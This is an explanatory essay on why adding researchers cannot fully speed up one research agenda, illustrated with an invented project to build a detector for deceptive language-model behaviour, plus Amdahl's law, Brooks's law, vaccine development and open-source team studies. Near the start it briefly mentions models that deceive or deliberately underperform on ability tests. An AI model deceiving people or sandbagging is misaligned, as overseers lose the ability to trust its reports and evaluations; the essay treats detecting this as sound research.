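# Serial dependencies and the limits of parallel work within one research agenda

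## What keeps researchers from working on everything at once?

Researchers work in parallel when they divide a problem and work on its parts at the same time. Adding people to a project usually brings results sooner, but twice as many researchers seldom finish in half the time. Some steps cannot usefully start until the results of others are known, larger groups spend more of their effort keeping one another informed, and separate teams sometimes do the same work without knowing it. These limits occur in factories, software firms and laboratories. They also matter in AI alignment, where funders and research groups must decide how many people to take on, how soon, and for which work.

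AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. This is hardest for systems so capable that people could no longer readily check or correct what the systems had done.

Most alignment work belongs to a research agenda, a connected programme of work on one problem using one family of methods. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (Arb Research, 2025) lists dozens of them. One is unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model after training. Another is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other, on the theory that true claims are easier to argue for than false ones. Agendas as different as these can proceed in parallel with little trouble, but difficulties arise when many people join the same one.

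A researcher-year is the amount of work one researcher does in a year, or twelve researchers do in a month. Calendar time is the time that passes from start to finish, however many people work. A funder can buy more researcher-years, but they shorten the calendar time only if people can do the work simultaneously. This matters most to people with short timelines, who expect AI systems able to do most human cognitive work to arrive within a few years. On that view, alignment research has a deadline, and results that come after it may be of little use.

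### An invented agenda: detecting deception

Suppose a small group sets out to build a detector for deceptive behaviour in a language model, an AI system that answers questions and carries out tasks in text. Real groups pursue the same aim. Shallow Review's *Lie and deception detectors*, a page on the website that accompanies Arb Research's review, lists possible uses such as flagging suspicious behaviour in deployment and catching models that deliberately underperform on ability tests. The group splits the job into eight tasks. The tasks and durations are made up, and each duration assumes one competent researcher working alone.

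| Task | What it needs first | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Definition: decide what counts as deception and write rules for labelling it | nothing | 3 |
| Recording tool: write software that saves a model's internal activity as it answers | nothing | 2 |
| Training examples: collect and label honest and deceptive answers | definition | 4 |
| Hard test: build situations in which a model has reason to deceive, and label what it does | definition | 4 |
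| Internal detector: train a classifier on the model's internal activity | recording tool, training examples | 3 |
| Text detector: train a classifier on the model's words alone | training examples | 2 |
| Comparison: run both detectors on the hard test and find out where they fail | both detectors, hard test | 3 |
| Trial: repair the better detector and run it on a model in daily use | comparison | 4 |

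The tasks would take one person 25 months. Two people could finish in 17 months. One could write the recording tool while the other worked on the definition, and later they could divide up the two sets of examples and then the two detectors. If only one person worked on each task, a third person would save no time, because the definition, the training examples, the internal detector, the comparison and the trial have to be done in that order and take 17 months in total. Each task after the first needs the result of the one before it, which is called a serial dependency. The chain of dependent tasks that takes longest is the critical path, and it sets the shortest possible calendar time for the project.

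In practice people can split some tasks further. Ten people could label examples much faster than one, but they could not settle a definition ten times as fast, because someone has to try each proposal against awkward cases, and the next proposal builds on what went wrong with the last. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, call this property of a problem its surface area, meaning how readily it divides into parts that people can work on at the same time. In 1932, they argue, the United States could have put 40% of its GDP into military uses of nuclear physics and probably still have had no atomic bomb by 1935, because the basic science was immature and nobody had yet broken the problem down into sub-problems such as enrichment and metallurgy. By 1942 physicists had a roadmap, and the Manhattan Project then took about three and a half years. The claim about 1932 is a historical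 judgement that cannot be tested, but it fits the invented agenda, which could occupy only a few people in its first three months, perhaps twenty once the labelling began, and only a few again during the comparison.

The dependence on labelled examples comes from real research. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue that testing a detector requires examples that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the field currently lacks such examples. They base this on conceptual arguments, earlier experiments and some case studies of their own, and they think several proposed workarounds are valuable but probably insufficient alone. Definitions of deception also differ. According to Shallow Review, some work on detectors requires an intention to deceive, while other work asks only whether the model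 states something it believes to be false. Under either definition, a false answer alone proves little, because the model may be mistaken. If Smith and colleagues are right, four months for the training examples is optimistic. Hiring more people to train detectors would not help much in the meantime, because nobody could reliably tell which detectors worked.

If six newcomers join in the fourth month to help with the labelling, they have to learn the definition and its borderline cases, and the person best able to teach them is the one who wrote it. If each newcomer takes up a week of her time, she loses six weeks in the middle of a task on the critical path. The team also has to meet about disputed labels and check that seven people's labels agree well enough to go into one dataset. This is coordination cost, meaning effort spent on training, communicating, dividing and recombining work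 instead of doing it. The newcomers may well do enough to make up for it over four months of labelling, but they might not over three months of analysing why a detector failed, which takes far more background knowledge.

Technical alignment organisations report a shortage of senior people to supervise the rest. In late 2025 MATS Research, which prepares people for work in AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about hiring. Even with enough money, each senior researcher could mentor only so many juniors before quality fell, and an organisation that grew too fast risked overwhelming its supervisors. Many therefore looked for recruits who needed hardly any supervision. The interviews yielded impressions rather than measurements, and the accounts differed. Some larger organisations clearly had room for more people, but their own headcount rules kept them from hiring.

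Last, suppose a group in another city has the same idea and spends four months collecting nearly the same training examples. This is duplication, effort that reproduces a result another team has reached or is about to reach. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why it hurts research more than manufacturing. A manufacturer with twice the labour, land and machinery can at least make twice as much of a product by doing the same thing twice, but a second copy of a paper or blueprint adds almost nothing because everybody can already use the first. (A second dataset does have some value as a check on the first.) Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, point out that duplication can be accidental or intentional. Two researchers may independently find the same improvement to inkjet printing,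 or two firms may knowingly race for one patent.

It is hard to say how much real work on deception is duplicated. Shallow Review's *AI deception evals* estimates that 30 to 80 full-time equivalents study and test for deceptive behaviour in AI models. Its list of their output includes two benchmarks with similar names, Liars' Bench and DeceptionBench, though similar names do not prove that two teams did the same work. The wide range of the estimate is more informative, because it suggests how hard it is to tell who is working on what. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, so the exact figures are rough, but a newcomer trying to find out what everyone else was building would face the same uncertainty.

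A group can often ease one of these limits only by making another worse. The two teams could avoid collecting the same examples by talking regularly, but this would take up time for both. The group could keep more people busy in the first three months by starting the hard test before settling the definition, but it might have to label everything again if the definition changed.

### Crowding and depletion

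When more people work on the same agenda at the same time, each gets less done because of waiting, meetings and repeated work. This fall in output per researcher is known as crowding. Jones and Williams call it the "stepping on toes" effect, though they mainly have duplication in mind. Growth economists summarize its strength in a single number, the crowding exponent.

Output per researcher can also fall because of depletion, regardless of how many people are working. Researchers tend to solve the easy problems first, which leaves the harder ones. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, compares this to fishing in a pond that holds only 100 fish, where each new fish may be harder to catch than the last. In the invented agenda, a first detector might pick up crude lies within weeks. The cases it missed, such as answers that mislead by omission, would take longer whoever worked on them.

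Jones's model allows for depletion, but also for the opposite effect, in which past discoveries make present researchers more productive. Economists call this standing on shoulders. For instance, once the group has its recording tool, every later detector is easier to build. Which effect is larger may differ between agendas, and from year to year within the same agenda.

The pond also helps show why crowding and depletion need different remedies. If its owner has paid for twenty boat-days of fishing, he can send out twenty boats for one day or four boats for five days. Twenty boats foul one another's lines, so four would probably catch more fish for the same money. But once 89 fish have been caught, the ninetieth is as hard to find under either plan. Similarly, a funder with money for twenty researcher-years can support twenty people for one year or four people for five. The four will spend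 less of their time waiting, explaining and repeating one another's work, but they will still meet the same hard problems once they have solved the easy ones. If anything, they will meet more of them, because they waste less effort on the way.

A research director who sees output per head falling needs to know whether the cause is crowding or depletion. If it is crowding, she can start earlier with fewer people, move some researchers to another agenda, or invest in better ways of dividing the work. Starting early with a small team does nothing about depletion, which may require a new method or a new problem. The two are easy to confuse in historical records because a growing field adds researchers in the same years in which it uses up its easy problems. Trammell proposes separating them experimentally by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem and comparing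 their progress over a fixed period. The separation would still be imperfect, since a larger group that gets further also reaches the harder problems sooner.

### A deadline, and a possible surge of AI researchers

Researchers can avoid crowding by spreading the work over more years, but not if a deadline is too close. If the invented agenda had to be complete in 12 months, adding researchers would not be enough to finish it as planned, because its critical path takes 17 months. The group would have to split the long tasks, start some of them by guessing at earlier results, or give up the trial. With 25 months, a single researcher could do everything. People disagree about how near the deadline for alignment is. For those who think it is near, this year's hiring decisions depend on which work more people can speed up.

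The supply of researchers may also be about to change. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* observes that AI companies increasingly use AI to accelerate AI research, and the same systems could do alignment research. The amount of research they could do depends on how many copies run at once and how fast each one works. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the computing hardware available for running models was growing about 2.5 times a year. Together, these trends would allow 25 times as many copies every year. At that rate, a company that could run the equivalent of two researchers today could run fifty in a year and 1,250 in two years. For the eight tasks in the table, two researchers were already enough to reduce the calendar time to 17 months.

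The estimate extrapolates past trends and assumes each copy's ability stays fixed, but more capable copies might find ways to divide work that people have missed. It also assumes that research effort, counted in equivalent human researchers, grows in line with the number of copies. Its authors call this assumption reasonable but open to disagreement, and crowding is one reason to disagree.

Trammell expects copies of an AI system to be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. That would make newcomers much easier to add. Human supervision could still be scarce. MATS Research heard that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than juniors, who often accept badly designed code. Identical copies also have similar biases and seem likely to try the same ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred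 Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Experiments also limit parallel work, because some of their computations must wait for earlier ones. More hardware allows more experiments side by side, but shortening any one of them takes an advance such as faster chips. Trammell concludes that only a finite number of AI researchers can usefully work at any given time. Better tools can raise that number, but he notes that hardly anyone has studied how fast.

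## How much time can extra researchers save when steps depend on one another?

In the invented agenda, a third researcher saved no time, which is an extreme case. Extra people usually save some time, though each saves less than the one before. The standard way to calculate the savings comes from an old argument among computer engineers about whether to build one fast processor or join many slower ones.

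Amdahl (1967) argued for using a single fast processor. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed were what he called data management housekeeping, which seemed to have to run in sequence. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve that load, but that cutting it to a third was highly improbable. He concluded that a machine would run at most five to seven times as fast as one processor, however many processors shared the rest of the work.

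### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's paper contained no equations, but the formula that bears his name is short. Suppose one worker needs one unit of time for a job. A share of it, s, is serial, so extra workers do nothing for it. N workers can divide the remaining share, 1 − s, evenly among themselves. The serial part still takes s, the rest takes (1 − s)/N, and the speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

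speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If 10% of a 60 researcher-month job is serial, one researcher needs 60 months to finish it. Ten researchers need 6 months for the serial part and 5.4 for the divisible part, or 11.4 in all, which is 5.3 times as fast. A hundred need 6.54 months, which is 9.2 times as fast, so the last 90 researchers save less than five months. Adding more researchers brings the time for the divisible part closer to zero, but the serial part still takes 6 months, so no number of researchers can do the job more than ten times as fast as one.

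The formula overestimates the time saved in one respect, because it leaves out the work of coordination. Amdahl estimated that two processors sharing a memory would need 2.2 times the hardware of one and deliver only 1.8 times the performance, since they need extra switching and sometimes try to use the same part of the memory at once. The formula also underestimates the savings in another respect, because it assumes everyone else is idle during the serial part, when some of them could often work on other tasks.

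### Work and span

A better estimate uses the whole pattern of dependencies. In a graph of this pattern, each task is a point, with an arrow to every task that needs its result. The work is the total effort, or the time one researcher would take alone. The span is the length of the critical path. *Scheduling Theory and Parallel Loops* (Chen, 2025), a lecture for programmers at MIT, gives two lower limits on the time N researchers need, which are the work divided by N and the span.

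Suppose an agenda has 60 researcher-months of work and an 18-month critical path. Five people would need at least 18 months to finish it, even though an equal share of the work is only 12 months each, because the steps on the critical path must be done in order. Adding more people would not lower that minimum.

There is also an upper limit on how long the project takes, provided that nobody sits idle while a task is ready to start. Graham (1966), in *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies*, proved that under this rule there is always a single chain of dependent tasks that somebody is working on whenever anybody else is idle. No chain takes longer than the 18-month critical path, so at most four of the five people are idle for at most 18 months, or 72 researcher-months in total. Adding the 60 researcher-months of work gives at most 132, so five people finish within 26.4 months.

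In general, the limit is the span plus (work − span)/N. The proof is an exercise in MIT's *Homework 5*. Amdahl's law gives the same limit if the whole critical path counts as the serial share, which is 30% here. It therefore describes the longest a busy team can take to finish a given set of tasks. Chen's lecture uses a simpler, looser limit, which would give 30 months here.

| Researchers | Fewest possible months | Most months, if nobody idles needlessly |
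|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 30 | 39 |
| 3 | 20 | 32 |
| 5 | 18 | 26.4 |
| 10 | 18 | 22.2 |
| 20 | 18 | 20.1 |

Dividing the work by the span gives 3.3, the average number of people this agenda can keep busy if it finishes in 18 months. Adding researchers beyond about that number mostly reduces the risk of a bad schedule.

Project managers use the same kind of graph in the critical path method. For each task, they work out the earliest date it can start and the latest date it can finish without delaying the whole project. Any time between those dates that the task doesn't need is slack. In the invented agenda, the recording tool has five months of slack, the hard test three and the text detector one. Speeding up any of these doesn't shorten the project. The other five tasks have no slack, so saving time on them shortens the project until another path becomes the longest. If someone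 cut the internal detector from three months to one, the project would shorten by only one month, because the text detector would then delay the comparison.

The order in which people do tasks matters too. Graham showed that adding a worker can even make a project longer if everyone takes the next available task from a fixed list. Suppose a three-month pilot must come before a ten-month study, and a two-month survey before three analyses of three months each. There is also a separate two-month task, and the study is last on the list. Two people can finish everything in 13 months. With a third person, the survey ends sooner, so all three analyses start before the study. The study then starts two months later than it did with two people, and the project takes 15 months. Moving the study to the top of the list reduces the total to 13 months again.

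All these limits assume that the tasks, their durations and their dependencies are known in advance. They also assume that each task occupies one person without interruption, that workers are interchangeable, and that handing over a result takes no time. Research violates each of these assumptions to some degree. A comparison of two detectors may show that the definition was wrong and send the group back to the start, and the only person who understands the recording tool may be busy when someone else needs it. The work can then take longer than 26.4 months. The 18-month minimum also applies only to this list of tasks, and a group that can split a task on the critical path can finish sooner.

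### When larger groups take on larger problems

By the 1980s many engineers took Amdahl's law as proof that machines with hundreds of processors were pointless. Denning (1988), in *Speeding Up Parallel Processing*, recalls that in 1986 Alan Karp of IBM offered $100 to anyone who could write a practical program that ran more than 200 times as fast on a parallel machine as on a single processor. Under Amdahl's law, 200 is the maximum speedup for a program if half a percent of its work is serial.

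In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson (1988) reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 on a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories. The three programs simulated stress in a beam, surface waves and an unstable fluid flow. Their serial shares were 0.4% to 0.8%, and at those shares Amdahl's formula would allow a speed-up of only about 110 to 200.

Gustafson got a different result because he held the running time fixed, not the size of the problem. He argued that scientists with a bigger machine usually run a more detailed simulation in about the same time, rather than running the old one faster. The parallel part of the work grows with the machine, while serial parts such as loading the program stay about the same size. If s′ is the serial share of the time spent on the large machine, the speed-up with N processors is s′ + (1 − s′)N. With s′ at 10%, a hundred processors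 do about 90 times as much work as one would in the same time.

Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, argues that the two laws are the same, and the arithmetic supports this. If a hundred workers spend a tenth of a year on serial work and the rest of the year on divisible work, one worker would need 90.1 years to do the same job, so the hundred workers are 90.1 times as fast. The serial part is 0.11% of the single worker's time, and Amdahl's formula gives the same speedup for that share.

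Gustafson's reply applies to a research agenda when the goal can grow. Fifty people working on the invented agenda for 17 months could test their detectors on thirty models instead of one, with many more kinds of deception, and end up with much stronger evidence. The extra people are therefore useful if the aim is to learn as much as possible before a certain date. But the first comparison would still arrive in month 13. A group that needs one particular answer within 12 months gains nothing from enlarging the project and has to shorten the critical path instead.

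### Shortening the chain

The most direct way to save time is to speed up each step, with better tools, more capable people or longer hours. Amdahl concluded the same about computers, arguing that effort spent on parallel speed was wasted unless serial speed rose by nearly as much. In the 60-month job with a 10% serial share, a manager with ten researchers could double the staff and finish in 8.7 months, or halve the serial part and finish in 8.4. With a hundred researchers, doubling the staff saves about a week, while halving the serial part saves three months. Some steps are hard to shorten, such as training a large model, which takes just as long however many people are waiting for it.

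A group can also start a later step by guessing the result of an earlier one. Suppose the group in the invented agenda has a promising draft definition after one month, and someone starts labelling the training examples without waiting two more months for the final version. If the draft turns out to be right, the project takes 15 months instead of 17. If it doesn't, the labeller has wasted two months of work and the project still takes 17. At even odds, the group wastes an average of one researcher-month and saves an average of one calendar month, which is worthwhile when time is short and labellers are available.

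Guessing ahead takes much more work when one guess depends on another. If each of ten successive results can come out in two ways, a group would have to prepare 1,024 versions of the final step to be ready for every combination.

Overlapping stages is less risky, because the later stage starts from partial results. The person training a detector could begin with the first thousand labels and add the others as they come in. Finally, a group may find a route with fewer dependencies. If a usable set of labelled examples already existed, the critical path would be four months shorter.

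### Vaccines in 2020

Developers of COVID-19 vaccines used all of these methods within a year. A vaccine typically takes about ten years or longer to develop, according to *COVID-19* (2020), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). The usual stages are laboratory and animal studies, then three phases of human trials with more volunteers in each, then a regulator's review. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) explains why companies normally take them in order. Each phase is expensive, and its results help a company judge whether the next one is worth paying for, so much of the waiting is a way to save money.

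Research on the COVID-19 vaccines began in January 2020. *Developing Covid-19 Vaccines at Pandemic Speed* (2020) records that Moderna's vaccine entered its first human trial on 16 March, less than ten weeks after the virus's genetic sequence was released. On 15 May the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, which supported six vaccines. The US regulator authorised two of them for emergency use in December, and vaccination outside the trials began in the United States on 14 December.

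GAO found that every company that had started phase 3, the largest trial, by January 2021 had done so before finishing phase 1. At least half of the six companies had begun human trials before completing certain animal studies. Officials at one company said they took three weeks to review phase 2 data before starting phase 3, instead of the usual six months. The companies also used vaccine designs that don't require growing the virus, and relied on safety data from earlier vaccines of the same design. One company skipped the search for the lowest effective dose, accepting that its doses might be larger than people needed.

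Companies also began large-scale manufacturing during the trials, before anyone knew which vaccines worked. By the end of 2020 the government had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines. Only part of that sum was at risk, since some of it paid for distribution and for doses that people later used. GAO reported that by August 2021 regulators had authorised three vaccines for emergency use. Private companies had reason to be wary of such risks, because the SARS and Zika epidemics ended before vaccines were ready, and manufacturers lost money when funding agencies moved their support elsewhere. Snyder, Tabarrok and colleagues (2021) modelled how governments should buy vaccines in a pandemic and concluded that buyers who want speed should pay for factories directly and bear most of the risk of failure.

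All six companies still tested their vaccines on a small number of people before starting a large trial. In the trials of the two vaccines authorised in December, volunteers received a second dose three or four weeks after the first, and researchers then followed them for a median of two months. A full licence application usually includes at least six months of safety data. After such quick trials, manufacturing also became a bottleneck. One factory waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that had once been ready to ship within a week. By the end of January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what the government had ordered for delivery by the end of March.

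Nobody can say how much of the time saved came from overlapping stages and how much from years of earlier work on the vaccine designs. The case does show that a buyer can remove a dependency that exists mainly to save money. It is weaker evidence about dependencies where the earlier result determines what the later step will be. Vaccine developers knew from the start what a phase 3 trial would involve, and they used phase 1 mostly to decide whether to go ahead. They had the kind of roadmap that Levin and Maas say physicists lacked in 1932. A group that has not yet defined deception cannot as easily pay to start the next step early, because the definition determines which examples it should collect.

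### Problems that resist parallel computing

Computer scientists study formally whether every chain of dependent steps can be shortened. Adding a million numbers one at a time takes 999,999 steps, each building on the last. With enough processors, a machine can instead add the numbers in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on, finishing in 20 rounds. Other problems seem to allow no such shortcut, such as predicting a row of cells in which each cell repeatedly changes according to its own state and those of its neighbours. Even with very simple rules, the only known general method is to work through the changes in order.

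Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, call a problem parallel if the number of successive steps it needs grows very slowly with its size, while the number of processors stays within reasonable limits. They call other problems inherently serial. They hypothesize that many important AI tasks, including mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and making a series of decisions, are inherently serial, so more parallel computing alone will not be enough. A machine can often cut the number of steps by using exponentially more processors, but this soon becomes impractical, much as it did for the group preparing 1,024 versions of its final step.

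The hypothesis assumes that some problems a single processor can solve in reasonable time are inherently serial. Most theorists believe this, but nobody has proved it. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that their arguments concern the hardest cases of a problem. Most cases in practice may be easy to divide, and a parallel method may give a good enough approximate answer.

Applying the theory to research requires an even larger leap. The theory covers precisely stated problems of growing size, whereas an agenda is a single project whose researchers may restate the question halfway through or settle for a different answer. A serial step in a computer can take less than a billionth of a second, so even an inherently serial computation may finish quickly. Anyone who claims that alignment research is mostly serial, as Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has done, has to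 argue from what alignment researchers actually do.

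## Does adding people to a late project make it later?

Managers of large software projects found in the 1960s that an added worker takes time to become useful and places a burden on others. The formulas for dividing work ignore both effects. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) drew on his time running the development of OS/360, an operating system for IBM's computers. More than 1,000 people worked on it at the peak, and it took about 5,000 person-years between 1963 and 1966. Brooks summarized one lesson in what he named Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." He admitted that this was an outrageous oversimplification.

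Brooks gives three reasons why adding people makes a late project later. Newcomers need training in the technology, the goals and the plan, and only people already busy with the project can train them. The team also has to divide the work again, which wastes some half-finished work and lengthens final testing. Finally, a larger team needs more communication. If everyone must coordinate with everyone else, a team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that must coordinate, so growing from five people to eight raises the number of pairs from 10 to 28.

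### A worked example

Suppose three newcomers join a team of five that has fallen behind. For two months the newcomers produce nothing, and training them takes up the time of one and a half veterans. The team therefore completes only 3.5 person-months of work each month, or 7 by the end of the training. After that, all eight work at full speed.

If 20 person-months of work remain when the newcomers arrive, the veterans alone would need four months. With the newcomers, 13 person-months remain after the training, and the remaining work takes 3.6 months, including the training. If only 10 person-months remain when the newcomers arrive, the veterans alone would need two months, but with the newcomers the work takes 2.4. At 15 person-months, it takes three months either way.

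The break-even point comes one month after the training ends, because the training takes three person-months of the veterans' time and three trained newcomers make that up in a month. The size of the original team makes no difference. In general, if k newcomers need T months of training and occupy v veterans, they shorten a project only if it would otherwise last more than T + vT/k months. Dividing the work again makes the break-even point later. If that wastes three person-months, the newcomers need four months to make up the lost work, and they save no time even on the project with 20 person-months left.

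Communication takes a larger share of a team's time as the team grows. Suppose communication within each pair of people takes one person-day a month, or about a twentieth of one person's time. Five people form 10 pairs, so they lose half a person-month and produce 4.5 person-months of work each month. Twenty people produce 10.5, but thirty produce only 8.25, because they form 435 pairs.

Brooks's own example gives his law less support than he suggests. Three programmers have four months for a job of 12 person-months, but the first month's work takes them two months. The manager adds two people, and one of the original three spends a month training them. Brooks concludes that the project ends just as late as if nobody had joined, which would be at the end of the fifth month. If training were the only extra work, seven person-months would remain after the third month, and five people could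 finish them in 1.4 months. For Brooks to be right, redividing the work and the extra testing would have to take another three person-months, a quarter of the original estimate. That could easily happen, but he offers no measurements.

Brooks also cites V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who thought that a large project could sustain staff growth of 30% a year, according to a note reproduced in O'Reilly's *Notes and References*. Vyssotsky thought faster growth would strain the informal contacts through which people find out what they need to know. The team in the worked example grew much faster than that, by 60% in a day.

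### Tests on open-source software

Researchers can check these ideas against open-source software by measuring how output changes with team size, because the code and the record of who changed what and when are public. Few of these projects have deadlines, so they cannot show whether adding people makes a late project later.

In 1913 the French agricultural engineer Maximilien Ringelmann reported that each member of a group achieves less as the group grows, which is now called the Ringelmann effect. This is a much weaker claim than Brooks's law, which requires the group's total output to fall, at least until the deadline has passed. If a team doubles and each member's output falls by a quarter, the team still produces 50% more.

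The programmer Eric Raymond argued that open-source projects avoid most communication overhead because contributors work on separate parts and deal mainly with a small core group. He also proposed Linus's law, named after the lead developer of Linux, which holds that if enough people look at a program, each bug will be easy for somebody. Schweik and English (2007), in *Brooks' Versus Linus' Law*, tested the two laws on projects hosted by the open-source website SourceForge. They counted a project as successful if it had released at least three versions over six months or more and had been downloaded more than ten times. They compared these projects with ones they classed as abandoned after a first release, for example because they had released one or two versions and then nothing for a year. The comparison left out 37,320 projects that had released nothing in the year or more since they registered.

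Schweik and English compared 46,374 projects and found that each additional developer was associated with 1.24 times the odds of success. About 26% of projects with one developer succeeded, compared with 74% of those with eleven. They took this as support for Linus's law but acknowledged that successful projects may also attract developers. Their data came from a single period in 2006, so they could not tell whether the developers or the success came first. They also measured whether projects survived, which is a poor guide to how fast the work went.

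Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts?*, divided the histories of 164 projects into five-day windows and compared the number of active developers in each window with the number of changes they submitted. On average, the number of changes rose as the number of developers to the power 4/3, so twice as many developers submitted about 2.5 times as many changes. The effect was weaker in projects with more than 30 to 40 developers.

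Sornette and colleagues suggest two explanations. One contribution may prompt another, as when someone fixes a bug in a colleague's new code. Or a few people may contribute far more than everyone else, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. In that case, a manager could not expect the same gain from adding average programmers. A third possibility is that an approaching release brings out more developers and makes each of them work harder that week.

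In 2016 Ingo Scholtes and colleagues reported the opposite. They studied 58 projects with more than 50 contributors each and measured output by the number of characters changed. Gut and Goldman repeated both analyses in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024). They report that in the version of Scholtes's analysis closest to Sornette's, output grew more slowly than the team in all 58 projects. Scholtes's group suspected that the need for coordination partly caused this. *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019) explains how they mapped which developers had revised whose code and used the density of that network as a rough measure of how much coordination a project needed.

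*Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022) has the most careful sample. It covers 201 projects hosted on GitHub, chosen so that teams of every size from 2 to 1,711 were well represented. Output per member was lower in larger teams on all eight measures of output. Among teams whose members collaborated to a similar degree, teams twice the size produced 22% to 30% less per member, which means 40% to 56% more in total. The finding therefore supports the Ringelmann effect but does not show that adding people delays a project.

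Those percentages may overstate the loss a manager should expect from hiring. Developers in larger teams tend to revise the code of more colleagues, and developers who do so tend to produce more. The percentages control for this difference, so they leave out a benefit that a growing team might get. Without that adjustment, the regression results of Gote and colleagues imply that output per member falls by only 13% to 21% when team size doubles. Team size alone also explained at most 11% of the variation in output per member, so other differences between teams matter far more.

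### Why similar data gave opposite answers

Both groups at first attributed the difference to the choice of projects. Of Sornette's 164 projects, 134 had fewer than 50 contributors, whereas Scholtes had chosen larger ones. Only three projects appeared in both samples. Gote and colleagues explain how a sample of small teams could mislead. As a small team grows, its members begin to revise more colleagues' code, which is associated with higher output. This can make larger teams look more productive per person even though, among teams with equally dense collaboration, the larger ones produce less per person. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It is a real risk on GitHub, where about 59% of the active collaborative projects that Gote and colleagues considered had only two to four members.

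Gut and Goldman checked how much the choice of projects mattered by applying each group's method to the other group's data. They then corrected a possible source of bias in each method. The table gives the number of projects in which output grew faster than the team.

| Method | Sornette's projects | Scholtes's projects |
|---|---|---|
| Sornette's | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| Sornette's, keeping all periods | 134 of 148 | 42 of 58 |
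| Scholtes's | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |
| Scholtes's, leaving out the first 330 days | 65 of 150 | 11 of 57 |

The choice of method affected the results more than the choice of projects. Sornette's group split each history into 250-day periods and, as far as Gut and Goldman could reconstruct, averaged only those with a statistically significant link between team size and output. This raised the average by discarding many periods in which the link was weak. The bias in Scholtes's method probably came from code that developers had written before they joined GitHub. When they uploaded it, a very small team seemed to produce an enormous amount in a few days, and the larger team's later work looked slow by comparison.

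Even after both corrections, and with all the projects pooled, the two methods' results still differed by 49 percentage points, down from 99, in the share of projects that gained from size. Some of the remaining gap may come from how each group counted a team, which Gut and Goldman did not test. Sornette's group counted only people who had submitted something in the same five days. A newcomer who spent two months reading the code would not be counted during that time, so the measure would miss part of the time that training takes. Scholtes's group counted everyone who had contributed in the previous 295 days, including people who had since left, which makes a team look larger and less productive than it is. Maillart and Sornette (2016) point out in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* that an open-source team has no clear boundary. A core group may write up to 90% of the code, while others contribute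 once or only report problems.

The choice of output measure seems a less likely cause. Sornette's group counted edited files and Scholtes's counted characters, but Gote and colleagues found that their eight measures rose and fell together across projects. However, all eight measure how much code people changed, not whether the program improved. If one developer introduces a bug and another fixes it, both changes count as output.

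Studies that use measures closer to finished software find less effect from team size in either direction. Gut and Goldman describe an analysis of industry projects by Lavazza and colleagues, which measured output by the functions a program offers its users. It found no reliable gain or loss from team size in most cases. *Evaluating the Impact of Collaboration Modes on Software Delivery Efficiency* (Buntov, 2025), a bachelor's thesis on 887 GitHub projects, counted releases and the amount of code in them. Both rose with team size up to about seven developers and then levelled off. The projects were all popular and actively maintained, so the thesis offers little evidence about teams in trouble.

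### From software to research

No open-source study measures how many months a newcomer needs to become useful, and in research this delay is probably the biggest drawback of adding people. In the invented deception agenda, a newcomer might learn the labelling rules in a week. If she takes up half of one veteran's time during that week, her work makes up for the lost time a week and a half after she starts, and the labelling lasts four months. Learning to work out why a detector failed might take her two months. If she again takes up half of a veteran's time while she learns, she needs three months to make up for it, which is as long as the whole comparison takes.

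Raymond's defence of open source also applies to only some research. It applies to the labelling, which people can do in separate batches, but not to the definition, where each change affects everyone else's work. Sornette and colleagues cite experiments in which groups worked together on one problem and members beyond the fifth added almost nothing.

Studies of team size in science mostly count authors and citations. *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi, 2007) examined 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents, and found that teams were producing a growing share of research and that their work was typically cited more often than work by individuals. Higher citation counts do not show that larger teams use people well. If six authors each work as long as a solo author and their paper receives twice as many citations, it receives a third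 as many per person.

Wu, Wang and Evans studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software products in *Large Teams Develop and Small Teams Disrupt Science and Technology* (2019). They found that small teams tended to produce disruptive work, while large teams tended to develop existing ideas. A paper counted as disruptive if later papers cited it without also citing the work it built on. Team size may not be the cause, since more people can work on a problem once it is well understood. This explanation would fit Levin and Maas's account of the atomic bomb.

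### The surgical team

Brooks preferred small groups of excellent programmers but thought they were too slow for the largest systems. He imagined ten people building OS/360, each seven times as productive as an ordinary programmer, with another sevenfold gain because they had fewer colleagues to talk to. Even with these generous assumptions, they would have needed ten years.

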